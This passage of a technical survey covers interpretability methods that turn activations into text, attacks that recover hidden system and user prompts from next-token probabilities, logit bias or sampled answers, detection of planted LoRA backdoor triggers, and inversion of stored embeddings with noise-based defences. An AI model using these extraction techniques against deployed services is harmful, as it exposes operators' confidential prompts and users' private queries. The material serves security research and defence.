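| Layer 7, head 9 | 0.196 | Afterwards, Mark and Mary went to the office. Mary gave a drink to | Mary gives |
| Layer 9, head 9 | 0.092 | After John and Crystal went to the school, Crystal gave a drink to | John receives |
| Layer 9, head 3 | 0.028 | After Jacob and Benjamin went to the store, Benjamin gave a drink to | The drink |
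| Layer 9, head 3 | 0.137 | Then, Shannon and Kenneth went to the store. Kenneth gave a kiss to | Neither name nor the drink |

The heads with the highest consistency for the recipient's name were the ones an earlier study had found, by other means, to move that name to the end of the sentence. This agreement is good evidence for the method. The drink was a new finding and seems irrelevant to the task.

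The conclusion can also depend on the tolerance. For head 9 in layer 7, all six listed samples closer than 0.03 begin with "After Mary and", while the four beyond 0.1 begin with "Afterwards". The head would seem to encode both the sentence's opening and the giver at a tolerance of 0.05, but only the giver at 0.2. For one head that encodes the recipient, the name stayed mostly the same at every distance below 0.2. Findings that hold across a range of tolerances are more convincing than those that depend on one.

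Luo and colleagues justify treating neighbours as equivalent by noting that later layers are continuous functions. Continuity implies that small enough differences have small effects, but not that 0.1 is small enough.

Compared with the generator from *InversionView*, theirs reduced the share of samples that fell outside the tolerance from 10.2% to 3.5% on average, and from 60.5% to 31.7% for the worst head. A generator that always returned the original would score 0%, so the measure reflects accuracy but not whether the samples cover the neighbourhood.

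The second test used Gemma-2-2B and prompts about an attribute of something, such as "People in [City] usually speak" for a city's language. At every layer, the samples identified the attribute more often than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did, which are networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a list of thousands. The comparison favored the generator, which had trained on these prompt templates, while each attribute had to be identified from a single SAE feature. A sample counted as correct if it matched a template for the right attribute, so the test shows that the activation preserves which attribute the prompt is about. It doesn't show that the model has worked out the answer.

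The third test gave Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-2-7B three example translations followed by a new word. Earlier researchers had copied the last-position state from such a prompt into the model's run on another prompt. If the first prompt has French examples followed by "lead" and the second contains only "black", the state copied at some middle layers makes the model answer "noir", French for "black", so the state holds the task. At later layers, the copied state makes the model answer "plomb", French for "lead". In Gemma, the samples agreed on the translation task from about layer 13 but on the word to translate only from layer 16. Luo and colleagues infer that attention adds the task first and the word later, which would explain why the answer changes from "noir" to "plomb". LLaMA showed the same pattern at layers 12 and 15. This is the strongest of the three results, because an intervention on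 the model supports what the samples suggest.

In these experiments, the generator worked reliably only on texts of a few dozen tokens, and people still had to propose each property to test. The abstract of the ICML version of *InverseScope* reports that the method now works on models with up to 14 billion parameters and on unfamiliar kinds of input.

### Training a generator to maximise the match

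Luo and colleagues train a new generator for each task. De Schamphelaere and colleagues train one generator for any direction in a model's residual stream, the running sum of layer updates at a token position. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). It starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and receives a direction $v$ in place of a special token. The score of a text $x$ is the best match at any position $t$:

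$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x)),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the state of the original, frozen Qwen at layer 42. Training has two stages:

1. In supervised training, the generator learns from eight million pairs of directions and texts. Half are activations with the text that produced them. The rest are SAE feature directions with the web passages that activate them most.
2. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes eight texts for each direction, and the frozen model reads them. The reward is the score over the last 16 tokens, minus a small penalty for length.

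The reward needs no human labels or judgement from a second model, and anyone can check an output by running Qwen on it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran this check for 486 activations from web pages outside the training data, subtracting the average activation before computing each cosine similarity.

| Source of the text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| MAEM, one sample | 0.76 |
| MAEM, best of 8 | 0.82 |
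| MAEM, best of 64 | 0.85 |
| Natural language autoencoder (writes a description), best of 2 | 0.61 |
| Best passage among 10 million tokens of web text | 0.57 |
| Untrained Qwen given the same activation, best of 8 | 0.19 |

Sampling 64 texts took about 3 seconds of GPU time per activation, compared with 275 for GCG and 932 for EPO. The texts were also fluent. Gemma-4-31B, an unrelated model, assigned them slightly higher probability than the original passages. The reward has no term for fluency, so the fluency probably comes from starting with a language model and training it first on real text. The researchers haven't tested how much further they could train the generator on this reward before its text degrades.

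The matches show which differences barely affect the score. One activation was taken at the word "contained" in a quotation about how milk from different mothers varies. The generator wrote that "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria", which scored 0.88. This kept the word, the sentence pattern and the idea of variation between mothers, but replaced milk with gut bacteria. For a Czech passage about computer terminals, the generator produced a largely Polish text that scored 0.83.

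A text can also score high without capturing the content a researcher cares about. One prompt asked for the capital of the largest island nation without naming Indonesia. The generator's texts named Indonesia in seven of eight samples, while the autoencoder's descriptions named Australia or New Zealand. Both sets of texts reached similar cosines, because the match peaked at the final "at" of the question and was near zero at "Indonesia". The forward pass confirmed that the texts ended like the prompt, but not that they named the right country.

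### Directions that no text produces

There are only finitely many prompts up to any given length, so almost no vector in the continuous activation space is exactly the activation of a prompt. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove under practical assumptions that steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour) gives activations that no prompt can produce. For such vectors, a search can at best find text whose activation points in a similar direction.

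The generator failed on random directions, as expected, with an average score of 0.05. It also failed to activate 6.5% of 512 SAE features it hadn't trained on, even with 64 samples. Most of these were rare features or ones that respond to layout, such as lists and tables. Text that activates them exists, because another language model could write it after seeing example passages. A low score can therefore mean either that no suitable text exists or that the generator failed to find it.

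Results were better for steering vectors. Across 334 text concepts, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the right concept from ten options 96% of the time after reading eight generated texts, compared with 61% after reading passages from a web search. Accuracy fell to 70% for code concepts and 42% for mathematics concepts. These figures don't measure whether the texts reproduce the vectors.

The difference matters most for hidden backdoors. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 32 small LoRA adapters, each of which makes Qwen produce certain words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Each adapter consists of one vector that detects the trigger and one that sets the direction the adapter adds to the residual stream. Given only that direction, the generator produced at least one of the hidden words in 85% of its samples, compared with 2% for web passages. An adapter works identically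 if both vectors change sign, so they tried both signs and kept the more successful one, which makes 85% an upper bound. When they scored the texts against another adapter's words, the rate was at most 2%.

Yet the generated texts matched these directions no better than web text matches random ones, with both reaching a best cosine of about 0.07. The generator had evidently learned to translate directions into words even when the words don't reproduce the direction. The forward-pass check would have rejected these texts, and the researchers knew the texts were right only because they had planted the words. Someone investigating an unknown adapter would need another test, such as checking whether the adapter makes the model produce the words the generator suggests.

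## Recovering hidden prompts from a model's outputs

People who use a language model through a chat service or an app receive only its output, never its hidden states. That output depends on text they can't see. Developers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of each user's message, and many treat it as confidential. Sometimes the hidden text is another person's request, as when somebody publishes a generated article without its prompt.

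Depending on the service, an attacker may get the probability of every possible next token, the probabilities of a few tokens, or only the generated text.

### Inverting the full distribution

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained the first inverter for next-token probabilities. They first checked whether these probabilities still depend on words far back in the text. In 100 Wikipedia passages, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared the model's predictions at later positions. The KL divergence, a measure of difference that gives most weight to likely tokens, can fall to zero with distance from the swapped word. Many bits of the stored probabilities still differed, so the remaining effect of the swap was mainly on the probabilities of unlikely tokens. These differences don't show that the earlier text can be recovered, so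 they trained the inverter to test this.

Their target was Llama-2 7B, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The inverter was T5-base, which takes vectors of length 768, so they cut the vector $\mathbf{v}$ of 32,000 probabilities into pieces of that length:

$$\mathbf{c}_i = \text{MLP}_i\big(\log \mathbf{v}_{768(i-1)+1\,:\,768i}\big), \quad i = 1, \dots, 42.$$

Zeros pad the last piece. The 42 vectors enter T5 as pseudo-tokens, and its decoder generates the prompt. Training used 2.33 million prompts, mostly instructions like those people give chat assistants.

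On held-out prompts from the same collection, the inverter recovered 26.6% exactly from the base model and 23.4% from the chat version. On two narrower collections, it recovered between 6% and 11%. In 2023, none of 20 jailbreak strings (messages that try to make a model repeat its instructions) recovered any of the same held-out prompts from the chat model, although one recovered 36.5% from the base model. An inverter that received generated text instead of probabilities also recovered none from the chat model.

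The errors resemble those of other trained inverters. In one example, the hidden question was whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in 1937, the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The reconstructed question was whether *The Catcher in the Rye* won the Pulitzer Prize in 1951, the year it was published. The reconstruction has the right form but the wrong book, and its date matches that book, so the date evidently came from T5's training.

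### Why a few thousand probabilities are enough

The 32,000 probabilities are not independent. A language model computes its scores as $\ell = Wh$, where $h$ is the final hidden state, of length $d$, and $W$ has one row $w_i$ for each vocabulary entry. The log-probability of token $i$ is

$$\log p_i = w_i \cdot h - \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}.$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it disappears if we subtract the log-probability of a fixed reference token $r$:

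$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r) \cdot h.$$

Each difference in log-probability is a linear function of $h$, so $d$ differences determine $h$ if the vectors $w_i - w_r$ are linearly independent. Computing $d$ differences takes $d + 1$ log-probabilities. Llama-2 7B has $d = 4{,}096$, so 4,097 suitable log-probabilities are enough, and the remaining 28,000 or so add no information about $h$.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens, hidden states of length 2, and the state $h = (1, 2)$. Let the full stop be the reference token.

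| Token | Row of $W$ | Score | Log-probability | Minus the full stop's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −2.47 | 1 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | −1.47 | 2 |
| the | (1, 1) | 3 | −0.47 | 3 |
| of | (2, −1) | 0 | −3.47 | 0 |
| . | (0, 0) | 0 | −3.47 | 0 |

An attacker who has the log-probabilities of "cat", "dog" and the full stop gets the differences 1 and 2. The row for "the" is the sum of the rows for "cat" and "dog", so its difference must be 1 + 2 = 3. The difference for "of" must be 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. These relations hold for every prompt because $W$ is always the same.

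Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this argument to build an inverter called PILS in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. PILS doesn't need $W$, because the differences are always the same linear recoding of $h$, and the inverter learns to work from that recoding. They used $d + 100$ randomly chosen tokens as a safety margin, since some tokens have nearly dependent rows.

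If the vectors $w_i - w_r$ span all $d$ dimensions, two prompts with different final states always have different next-token probabilities in exact arithmetic. The attacker therefore has the same information as someone who holds only the last hidden state. SIPIT needs the states at every position, but the service returns predictions only from the end of the prompt onwards.

### Using several output steps

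An inverter can use the probabilities from many steps of the model's answer when each step takes 4,196 numbers instead of 32,000. PILS turns each step into one pseudo-token for T5-base. Nazir and colleagues trained PILS on the same two million prompts as the 2023 inverter. The table shows exact match for Llama-2 7B Chat. The coding requests and assistant conversations come from collections outside the training data.

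| Inverter | Instructions | Coding requests | Assistant conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 1 step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| PILS, 1 step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS, 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps and tested on 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

With one step, both inverters have the same information, so their differences on unfamiliar prompts come from training. The large gains come from the additional steps.

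An inverter can also use more steps at test time than it had in training. Nazir and colleagues say in their abstract that doubling the steps from 16 to 32 adds 5 to 27 points, but their tables show gains of 0.2 to 33 points.

| Exact match with 16 and then 32 test steps | Instructions | Coding requests | Assistant conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 40.5% → 45.4% | 23.4% → 56.7% | 6.6% → 9.9% |
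| Llama-2 7B | 44.7% → 51.2% | 34.6% → 48.1% | 27.8% → 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.2% → 32.6% | 12.1% → 21.6% | 4.9% → 5.1% |

They attribute much of the benefit to repetition. Base models often copy the prompt word for word, and chat models paraphrase it. Asked for a Python script that averages the numbers in an array, Llama-2 Chat opened with a sentence of about 18 tokens that repeated the request almost word for word. 16 steps cover nearly all of that sentence, which probably explains the 33-point jump on coding requests. Repetition doesn't explain all of the benefit, though. In one prompt, the inverter became confident of "afraid" when the model produced "fear", but it became confident of "felt" when the model produced only "have".

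Each probability vector also reveals which token the model preferred, so PILS receives the answer's text along with the probabilities. Nazir and colleagues trained PILS on two million prompts but compared it with a text-only inverter trained on 30,000, so we can't tell how much of PILS's lead comes from the probabilities and how much from the training data. A useful control would be the same inverter, trained on the same two million prompts, with only the generated words as input.

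Repetition also makes simple jailbreaks hard to beat on base models. The best jailbreak string recovered 61.5% of the coding requests and 64.5% of the conversations from Llama-2 7B, more than PILS did with 32 steps.

System prompts were much harder to recover. On real system prompts from OpenAI's store of customised chatbots, PILS scored 10.8 on BLEU, and 16.4 after further training on 50 examples. The model answered only one question per hidden prompt, "Who are you?", so its answer was unlikely to cover most of the instructions.

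To use PILS on a model with a different vocabulary, the researchers looked for a hidden state of the original model that would give similar log-probabilities. Using only the tokens in both vocabularies (24,184 for Llama-2 and Mistral), they solved the least-squares problem $W_{\text{shared}}\,x = \ell_{\text{shared}}$ for $x$, then gave the inverter the probabilities that $x$ would produce. An inverter trained on Llama-2 7B Chat reached a token F1 of 38 on Mistral-7B's answers to general instructions, compared with 61 for the text-only inverter. Probabilities seem to contain patterns specific to one model, which help the inverter on that model but mislead it on another. The wording of answers differs less between models than the probabilities of unlikely tokens do.

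### Probabilities that the service withholds

Many services return only the few most likely tokens' log-probabilities, or none. An attacker may still be able to measure the rest through logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to one token's score. With the temperature at 0, the model always outputs the token with the highest score. The attacker raises the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and uses binary search to find the smallest bias $\beta_i$ that does this. That bias is the gap between the token's score and the top score, so

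$$\log p_i - \log p_r = \beta_r - \beta_i.$$

In the five-token example, "cat" needs a bias of 2 to overtake "the", and the full stop needs 3, which gives the correct difference of 1. The attacker learns this from the output text alone, so hiding log-probabilities gives no protection if the service still offers logit bias and deterministic output.

If the gaps are up to 32 and the attacker wants to measure them to within 0.01, each token takes about 12 requests. Nazir and colleagues compare the two approaches on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has 100,277 vocabulary entries and, by an outside estimate, hidden states of roughly 4,600 numbers. Measuring every token would take around 1.2 million requests, while measuring only enough tokens to determine $h$ would take about 55,000.

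The saving applies to each output step, but PILS needs many steps for its best results. Its 51% on Llama-2 Chat used 64 steps, or about 269,000 log-probabilities, eight times as many as the 2023 inverter required. With GPT-3.5 Turbo's larger vocabulary, the two methods would require the same number of log-probabilities at about 21 steps.

### Inverters that need only text

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, introduced output2prompt, which trains T5-base as an inverter to reconstruct a hidden prompt from ordinary answers to it. The method samples 64 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.5 so that they differ.

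Sixty-four answers of 64 tokens make 4,096 tokens. In a standard encoder every token attends to every other, which is about 16.8 million pairs. The answers are independent of one another, so Zhang and colleagues encode each one separately and join the results:

$$h = \text{Enc}(y_1) \oplus \text{Enc}(y_2) \oplus \cdots \oplus \text{Enc}(y_{64}).$$

This leaves 262,144 pairs, a 64th of the total. In their comparison it lowered exact match from 25.0% to 21.1%.

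Output2prompt recovered 21.1% of instruction prompts exactly from Llama-2 Chat and 41.0% from the base model, after training on 30,000 prompts. Exact recovery from generated text is therefore possible, although the 2023 experiment had seemed to rule it out. Increasing the number of answers from 64 to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7. Scores were much lower on unfamiliar prompts, with a BLEU of 2.5 and an exact match rate close to zero on prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online.

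To recover a system prompt, the attacker sends the chatbot four innocuous queries, one of which asks it to describe itself in 16 short sentences. An inverter trained on synthetic system prompts scored a BLEU of 36.8 on other synthetic prompts but only 6.4 on 29 real ones.

Output2prompt depends on many answers and enough training prompts. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, retested it with a single answer per user prompt and 15,000 training prompts per dataset. It recovered 4.0% of user prompts exactly, and none of 500 synthetic system prompts even when given several answers for each. Their inverter uses the frozen target model as the decoder and trains only an encoder, which turns answers into vectors that the target model takes as input. On average, this raised BLEU by 4.8 points over the baselines. The method requires the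 target's weights, so it can be used on services that run openly published models.

Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, avoid training altogether. They give GPT-3.5 five answers and ask what prompt could have produced them. With one answer, GPT-3.5 tended to mistake details of the answer for parts of the prompt. A prompt about start-up ideas came back with "cybersecurity" in it because the answer had mentioned it. Using five answers reduces this, because such details usually vary from answer to answer. The full method improves its guesses by trying them out:

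1. GPT-3.5 proposes five candidate prompts.
2. The target model answers each one. The algorithm compares that answer with the five originals using ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words, and averages the mean and the maximum of the five scores.
3. GPT-3.5 describes how each new answer differs from the originals and revises the candidate accordingly.
4. The algorithm keeps the best candidates and repeats the process five times.

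The maximum matters because answers to the same prompt can vary widely. A candidate whose answer overlaps 0.9 with one original answer and 0.4 with the other four scores 0.7, while a candidate whose answer overlaps 0.6 with all five scores 0.6.

Recovering one prompt takes about 230 requests. Li and Klabjan report only the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and recovered prompts, which is 6% higher than output2prompt's on Llama-2 Chat and 11% higher on GPT-3.5. In this comparison, output2prompt seems to have received the same five answers, although it was trained on 64 per prompt.

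The third approach needs only one answer from the target model to recover a prompt. In *PTP* (previous-token prediction), Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write backwards. They have the target model generate 256 tokens after each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, then reverse each sequence. A new model, starting from random weights, learns to predict the next token in these reversed sequences, which is the previous token in the originals. They then train it further on 400 real prompts with the target's answers. For the question "Who wrote Emma?" and the answer "Jane Austen did.", the model would receive ". did Austen Jane" and should continue with "? Emma wrote Who".

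The model learns to recover prompts mostly from the synthetic text. Without it, 400 prompts were too few for the model to learn a useful inverse. One pass over the vocabulary requires generating about 38 million tokens, which takes roughly an hour on one large GPU.

On 100 shared ChatGPT prompts answered by the small model Qwen3-0.6B, PTP scored a BLEU of 63 and a ROUGE-L of 67. Output2prompt, trained on 30,000 prompts plus the same 400, scored 41 and 70. PTP therefore recovers longer exact phrases, but not more of the words in order. The paper's "exact match" of 64.8% probably counts matching tokens rather than whole prompts, so it isn't comparable with the other figures in this section. A whole-prompt match rate couldn't be higher than the paper's token F1, as this figure is, and with 100 prompts it would be a whole-number percentage.

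Suhail and colleagues also found the chat model easier to invert than the base model, with a BLEU of 63 against 41. With PILS and output2prompt, the Llama-2 chat model was harder to invert than the base model. The studies differ in target model, prompts and inverter, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Preparation | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output2prompt | 64 | 30,000 prompts with answers | BLEU 57, Llama-2 Chat |
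| Reverse prompt engineering | 5 | None, but 230 requests for each prompt | Cosine 0.90, GPT-3.5 |
| Previous-token prediction | 1 | About 150,000 generated sequences per pass, then 400 prompts | BLEU 63, Qwen3-0.6B Chat |

### Same answers, different prompt

A model's answer usually can't determine the prompt uniquely, because many prompts lead to the same answer. Suhail and colleagues define the attacker's goal as the set $\mathcal{X}_y$ of all prompts whose answers are sufficiently similar to the observed answer $y$. For one answer about researching competitors' prices, their model recovered the original question, "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" It also sampled a question about what tactics a company could use to do the same. Both questions plausibly belong to the set, and an attacker can't tell from the answer which one the user typed.

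Sampling more answers narrows the set of candidate prompts slowly. Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the distributions of answers to two prompts, which equals the average evidence, in log-odds, that one answer gives for the true prompt over the other. An attacker needs about $\ln(100)/D$ answers to reach odds of 100 to 1, or about 4,600 answers if $D$ is 0.001. Next-token probabilities can distinguish such prompts with far less sampling, because they directly show small differences in tokens that would hardly ever appear in sampled text, such as one with a probability of one in a million.

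Some parts of a prompt may have no visible effect on the answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that tells the model to act as a historical analyst, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user types "CHANGE". Someone who never types the word would recover only the historian instruction. The instruction to switch roles still affects the hidden state and the probabilities, though perhaps too weakly for an inverter to recover it.

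Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. To copy a commercial chatbot, a prompt that makes another model behave the same way is as good as the original. To learn what a particular person asked, or to find a name in the prompt, the wording is what counts. Exact match and BLEU measure wording. Measures of similar behaviour are less reliable:

- **Embedding similarity** is high even for poor reconstructions. When Morris and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to guess prompts from examples, the guesses had a BLEU of 2.7 and a cosine similarity of 0.75. The scale also depends on the encoder. Li and Klabjan's recovered prompts averaged 0.90 with one OpenAI encoder and 0.71 with another.
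- **A language model's opinion** was Zhang and colleagues' second measure. They asked GPT-4o whether two prompts would be likely to produce similar outputs, without running either. On a set of role-playing prompts, further training raised BLEU from 2 to 15 and cosine similarity from 0.84 to 0.92, but lowered the share of "yes" answers from 77% to 55%.
- **Running the recovered prompt** tests behaviour directly. Suhail and colleagues did this and found that PTP's answers matched the originals with a BLEU of 65, about the same as the 63 for the prompts. Most of the matching answers may therefore come from prompts that the inverter recovered almost exactly, which would say little about differently worded ones.

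A recovered prompt that fits the observed answers won't necessarily produce the same behaviour on new inputs. Li and Klabjan tested a system prompt that told the model to draw whatever object the user named, using only keyboard characters. The five answers were identical drawings of a cat, and the recovered prompt asked for a drawing of a cat. That prompt fits all five answers, but a chatbot built on it would fail if a user asked for a house.

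A recovered prompt can be useful even when it differs from the original. Li and Klabjan inferred prompts from marketing plans, game designs and song lyrics, adapted them to new subjects, and compared the results with text from standard templates. Seven raters judged each of 12 examples, and 79% of their votes went to the recovered prompts. This small test measured whether the prompts were helpful, not whether they resembled the originals.

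### What restricting the interface prevents

If a service removes the logit bias setting, an attacker can't run the binary search and has only the probabilities the service returns. Nazir and colleagues noted in 2025 that some services had dropped the setting while others still offered it. Five log-probabilities per step give only four differences, whereas determining Llama-2's final state takes 4,096. The differences would add up over a long answer, but nobody in these studies trained an inverter on such data.

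Morris and colleagues tested several restrictions by feeding altered probabilities to their inverter. Hiding part of the distribution made reconstruction much worse, and it stayed poor until almost all 32,000 values were restored. About 4,100 suitable values determine the rest, so missing information can't explain this. The more likely cause is that the inverter had trained on complete vectors and couldn't handle gaps. An attacker who trained on the restricted data might do much better, as PILS does with a random subset.

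The same doubt applies to temperature. Raising or lowering it reduced recovery in their tests, but a temperature $\tau$ only divides every score difference by $\tau$. An attacker who knows $\tau$ can undo this by multiplying the differences by $\tau$, except for rounding errors, which become serious when a low temperature pushes most probabilities close to zero.

Morris and colleagues conclude that the only foolproof protection is to return text alone and fix the temperature at 0. But the binary search, as they describe it, works under exactly those conditions, so the provider would also have to remove logit bias. Even then, the text can still reveal the prompt. Fixing the temperature removes the variation that output2prompt needs to recover a user's prompt, but previous-token prediction needs only one answer, and an attacker seeking a system prompt can get varied answers by asking different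 questions.

Filters that look for jailbreak attempts don't help against text inverters either, because the inverters' questions are ordinary. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put confidential information in system prompts, and not to rely on secrecy to stop others from copying an application. The evidence for the risk of copying is stronger than the evidence for the risk to confidential details. Text-only attacks on real system prompts have recovered the general purpose but little of the wording, so an exact password or a dormant instruction would probably stay hidden. A successful jailbreak could still make the model print it.

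## Privacy risks of stored vectors and the defences against them

An attacker can infer a hidden prompt from a service's ordinary output, but inverting an embedding or hidden state requires the vector itself. The risk therefore depends on who can obtain the vectors and what their owner does to them before storing or sending them.

### Where vectors leave their owner's control

Many stored embeddings belong to retrieval-augmented generation systems. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems usually work. The system cuts documents into chunks, embeds each chunk and stores the vectors. When a user asks a question, the system finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's and gives their text to a language model along with the question.

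The system therefore needs the text as well as the vectors. If one service holds both, a thief doesn't need inversion. Inversion matters when the owner keeps the text and sends out only the vectors, as with the hosted databases that Morris and colleagues describe. The service returns the index number of the matching document, and the owner looks up the text locally.

| Place | What an outsider could obtain | Who the outsider might be |
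|---|---|---|
| Hosted vector database | One embedding per chunk | The provider, its staff, or someone who breaches it |
| Backups and old index files | Embeddings, including those of deleted records | Anyone who can read the storage |
| Cache of earlier questions | Embeddings of short questions | The same |
| Cache of a model's internal states | Vectors for every token of a prompt | The operator, or another customer if the cache is badly isolated |
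| Split inference | Hidden states for every token at one layer | The company that runs the remaining layers |

Some services embed each question and reuse an earlier answer if a new question is similar enough. Questions are usually short, and embedding inversion works best on short texts.

Language model services also cache the keys and values that attention computes from the hidden states, which saves computation when many prompts begin the same way. In a Llama-type model, the first layer's values depend only on the token at each position. Someone with the weights could compute these values once for the whole vocabulary, then recover the prompt from a stolen cache by looking up which token matches the values at each position.

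In split inference, a phone or a company's own server runs the first few layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a larger machine, which runs the rest. If the recipient knows the weights of the first layers, it can run the token-by-token search for the input text.

### Vectors that remain after deletion

Many vector databases use a hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), which links each vector to some of its nearest neighbours. A search moves repeatedly to whichever neighbour is closest to the query. Removing a vector would break paths that other searches use, so databases often only mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results, which is called soft deletion.

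Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested what remains in storage. They embedded 5,000 Wikipedia articles, each cut to 512 characters, and deleted 500 of them from three systems. The evidence varies in strength:

- **ChromaDB** returned nothing for the deleted records, but the researchers read all 500 vectors from its index file, almost unchanged.
- **FAISS** is a search library, and its HNSW index has no delete function. The vectors remained because the software offers no way to remove them.
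- **Weaviate** used more storage after the deletion than before, 55.4 MB compared with 52.5 MB. The researchers couldn't read vectors from its file format, so this is consistent with retention but doesn't prove it.

Some systems remove deleted vectors later in a batch, so the period of exposure varies.

The researchers inverted the ChromaDB vectors with the published vec2text model for GTR-base. The reconstructions had a ROUGE-L of only 20.7 out of 100, and part of that score doesn't come from information in the vectors. In another of their experiments, the same inverter scored 7.3 on vectors that were almost entirely noise, because any two English passages share some common words in the same order. That 7.3 is a better baseline than the one the paper uses, which is the score of 0 for encrypted vectors. Encrypted vectors are effectively random bytes, and when read as numbers they probably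 include values so extreme that the inverter writes nothing usable.

The low score doesn't mean the deleted vectors are safe. The inverter was trained on 32-token passages, but 512 characters of English is over 100 tokens, so even a perfect copy of the first 32 tokens would score only 40 to 50.

The attack recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, but the inverter had trained on Wikipedia, so some of these names and places may have come from its training data. It also recovered 49.9% of surnames from 1,000 invented clinical records. In a control with 200 random vectors, it often produced a name but never a correct one, so the recovered surnames came mostly from the vectors. It gave the right gender for 73.4% of the invented patients, while guessing would be right about half the time. It never recovered a date of birth or a record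 number.

ROUGE-L was about 0.5 on real hospital notes. Further training on medical text raised it to 7.7, and adding a wider search gave 23.2 on the records kept for that test.

The paper also claims that an attacker doesn't need to know which encoder produced the vectors, but the experiment doesn't test this. The researchers used three other encoders to measure how similar the finished reconstructions were to the originals, but didn't invert vectors from those encoders. On embeddings from OpenAI, the attack scored 2.0.

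Soft deletion matters most to people who have asked for their data to be erased, because a thief who copies an index gets the live vectors anyway. These people's vectors may remain in backups until someone builds a better inverter. Some attacks don't need an inverter. Simply comparing embeddings of deleted face photographs with the remaining photographs identified the right person 99% of the time.

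### Search and inversion use the same distances

A defence has to disrupt inversion without ruining search, and both depend on the distances between vectors. Stack the original embeddings as the rows of a matrix $V$ and the defended ones as the rows of $V'$. If the defence preserves every dot product exactly, then

$$V'V'^\top = VV^\top,$$

and this implies $V' = VQ$ for some matrix $Q$ that only rotates or reflects the space. Anyone who learns $Q$ can undo it. Every other defence must either distort the distances or hide them from the machine that does the searching.

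Search needs less precision than exact recovery of the input text. A search engine only has to rank the right document above the others, while vec2text's later corrections can depend on differences in cosine similarity of less than 0.01. Adding noise to stored vectors or rounding them can therefore disrupt recovery while affecting search less.

These defences can't hide a text's topic, however. Someone who can produce query vectors for an index can embed "cancer diagnosis" and see which stored vectors are closest. Preventing this would also stop legitimate users from searching the index by meaning.

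### Random noise and rounding

Morris and colleagues tested the simplest defence, which adds random noise to every entry of the embedding:

$$\phi_{\text{noisy}}(x) = \phi(x) + \lambda\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, I).$$

They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which is 1 when the first ten results are in the best possible order. The table gives their averages for GTR-base on texts of up to 32 tokens. The cosine column follows from the formula for a vector of length 1 with 768 entries.

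| Noise $\lambda$ | Typical cosine with the original | NDCG@10 | BLEU of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.9996 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The paper's text says that search still works at $\lambda = 0.1$, but its table shows that search collapses there. The text also reports a 10% fall in BLEU at that level, which actually occurs at $\lambda = 0.001$.

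Adding noise with standard deviation $\lambda = 0.01$ to each of a stored vector's 768 dimensions reduces search quality by 2% and the BLEU score of the reconstructed text by 87%. Only the noise along the query's direction affects a similarity score, so the score's error is about $\lambda$. The whole vector moves by about $\lambda\sqrt{768}$, or 28 times as far, and all of that displacement affects the inverter's input.

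Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five collections and found the same pattern, with the best trade-off again at a noise level of 0.01. Feng, Ma and colleagues (*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, 2026) used the same noise level as a baseline on ten collections. NDCG fell by at most 0.013, while ROUGE-1 (single-word overlap) fell from an average of 91 to 40. Some of the remaining overlap comes from common words that any English text would share.

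Chakraborttii and colleagues conclude that noise fails as a defence, but the weakest noise they tried was 0.048, almost five times the level that had worked. At 0.048, search found only 56% of the correct top-ten results, and ROUGE-L fell to 8.3, close to the 7.3 that the inverter gets from noise alone. They treat that remaining score as leakage that noise can't remove, although generic English gets about the same score.

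A more serious weakness is that all four tests used inverters trained on clean embeddings. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on noisy ones might recover more. Information theory gives an upper limit on what a noisy vector of length 1 can carry:

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{d\lambda^2}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

With $d = 768$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a noisy embedding can carry at most about 1,460 bits, while 32 tokens of ordinary English take roughly 100 to 130 bits to encode. Real embeddings carry less than this limit because they occupy only part of the space, but the noise doesn't rule out exact recovery. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the limit is about 68 bits, too few to recover the exact wording.

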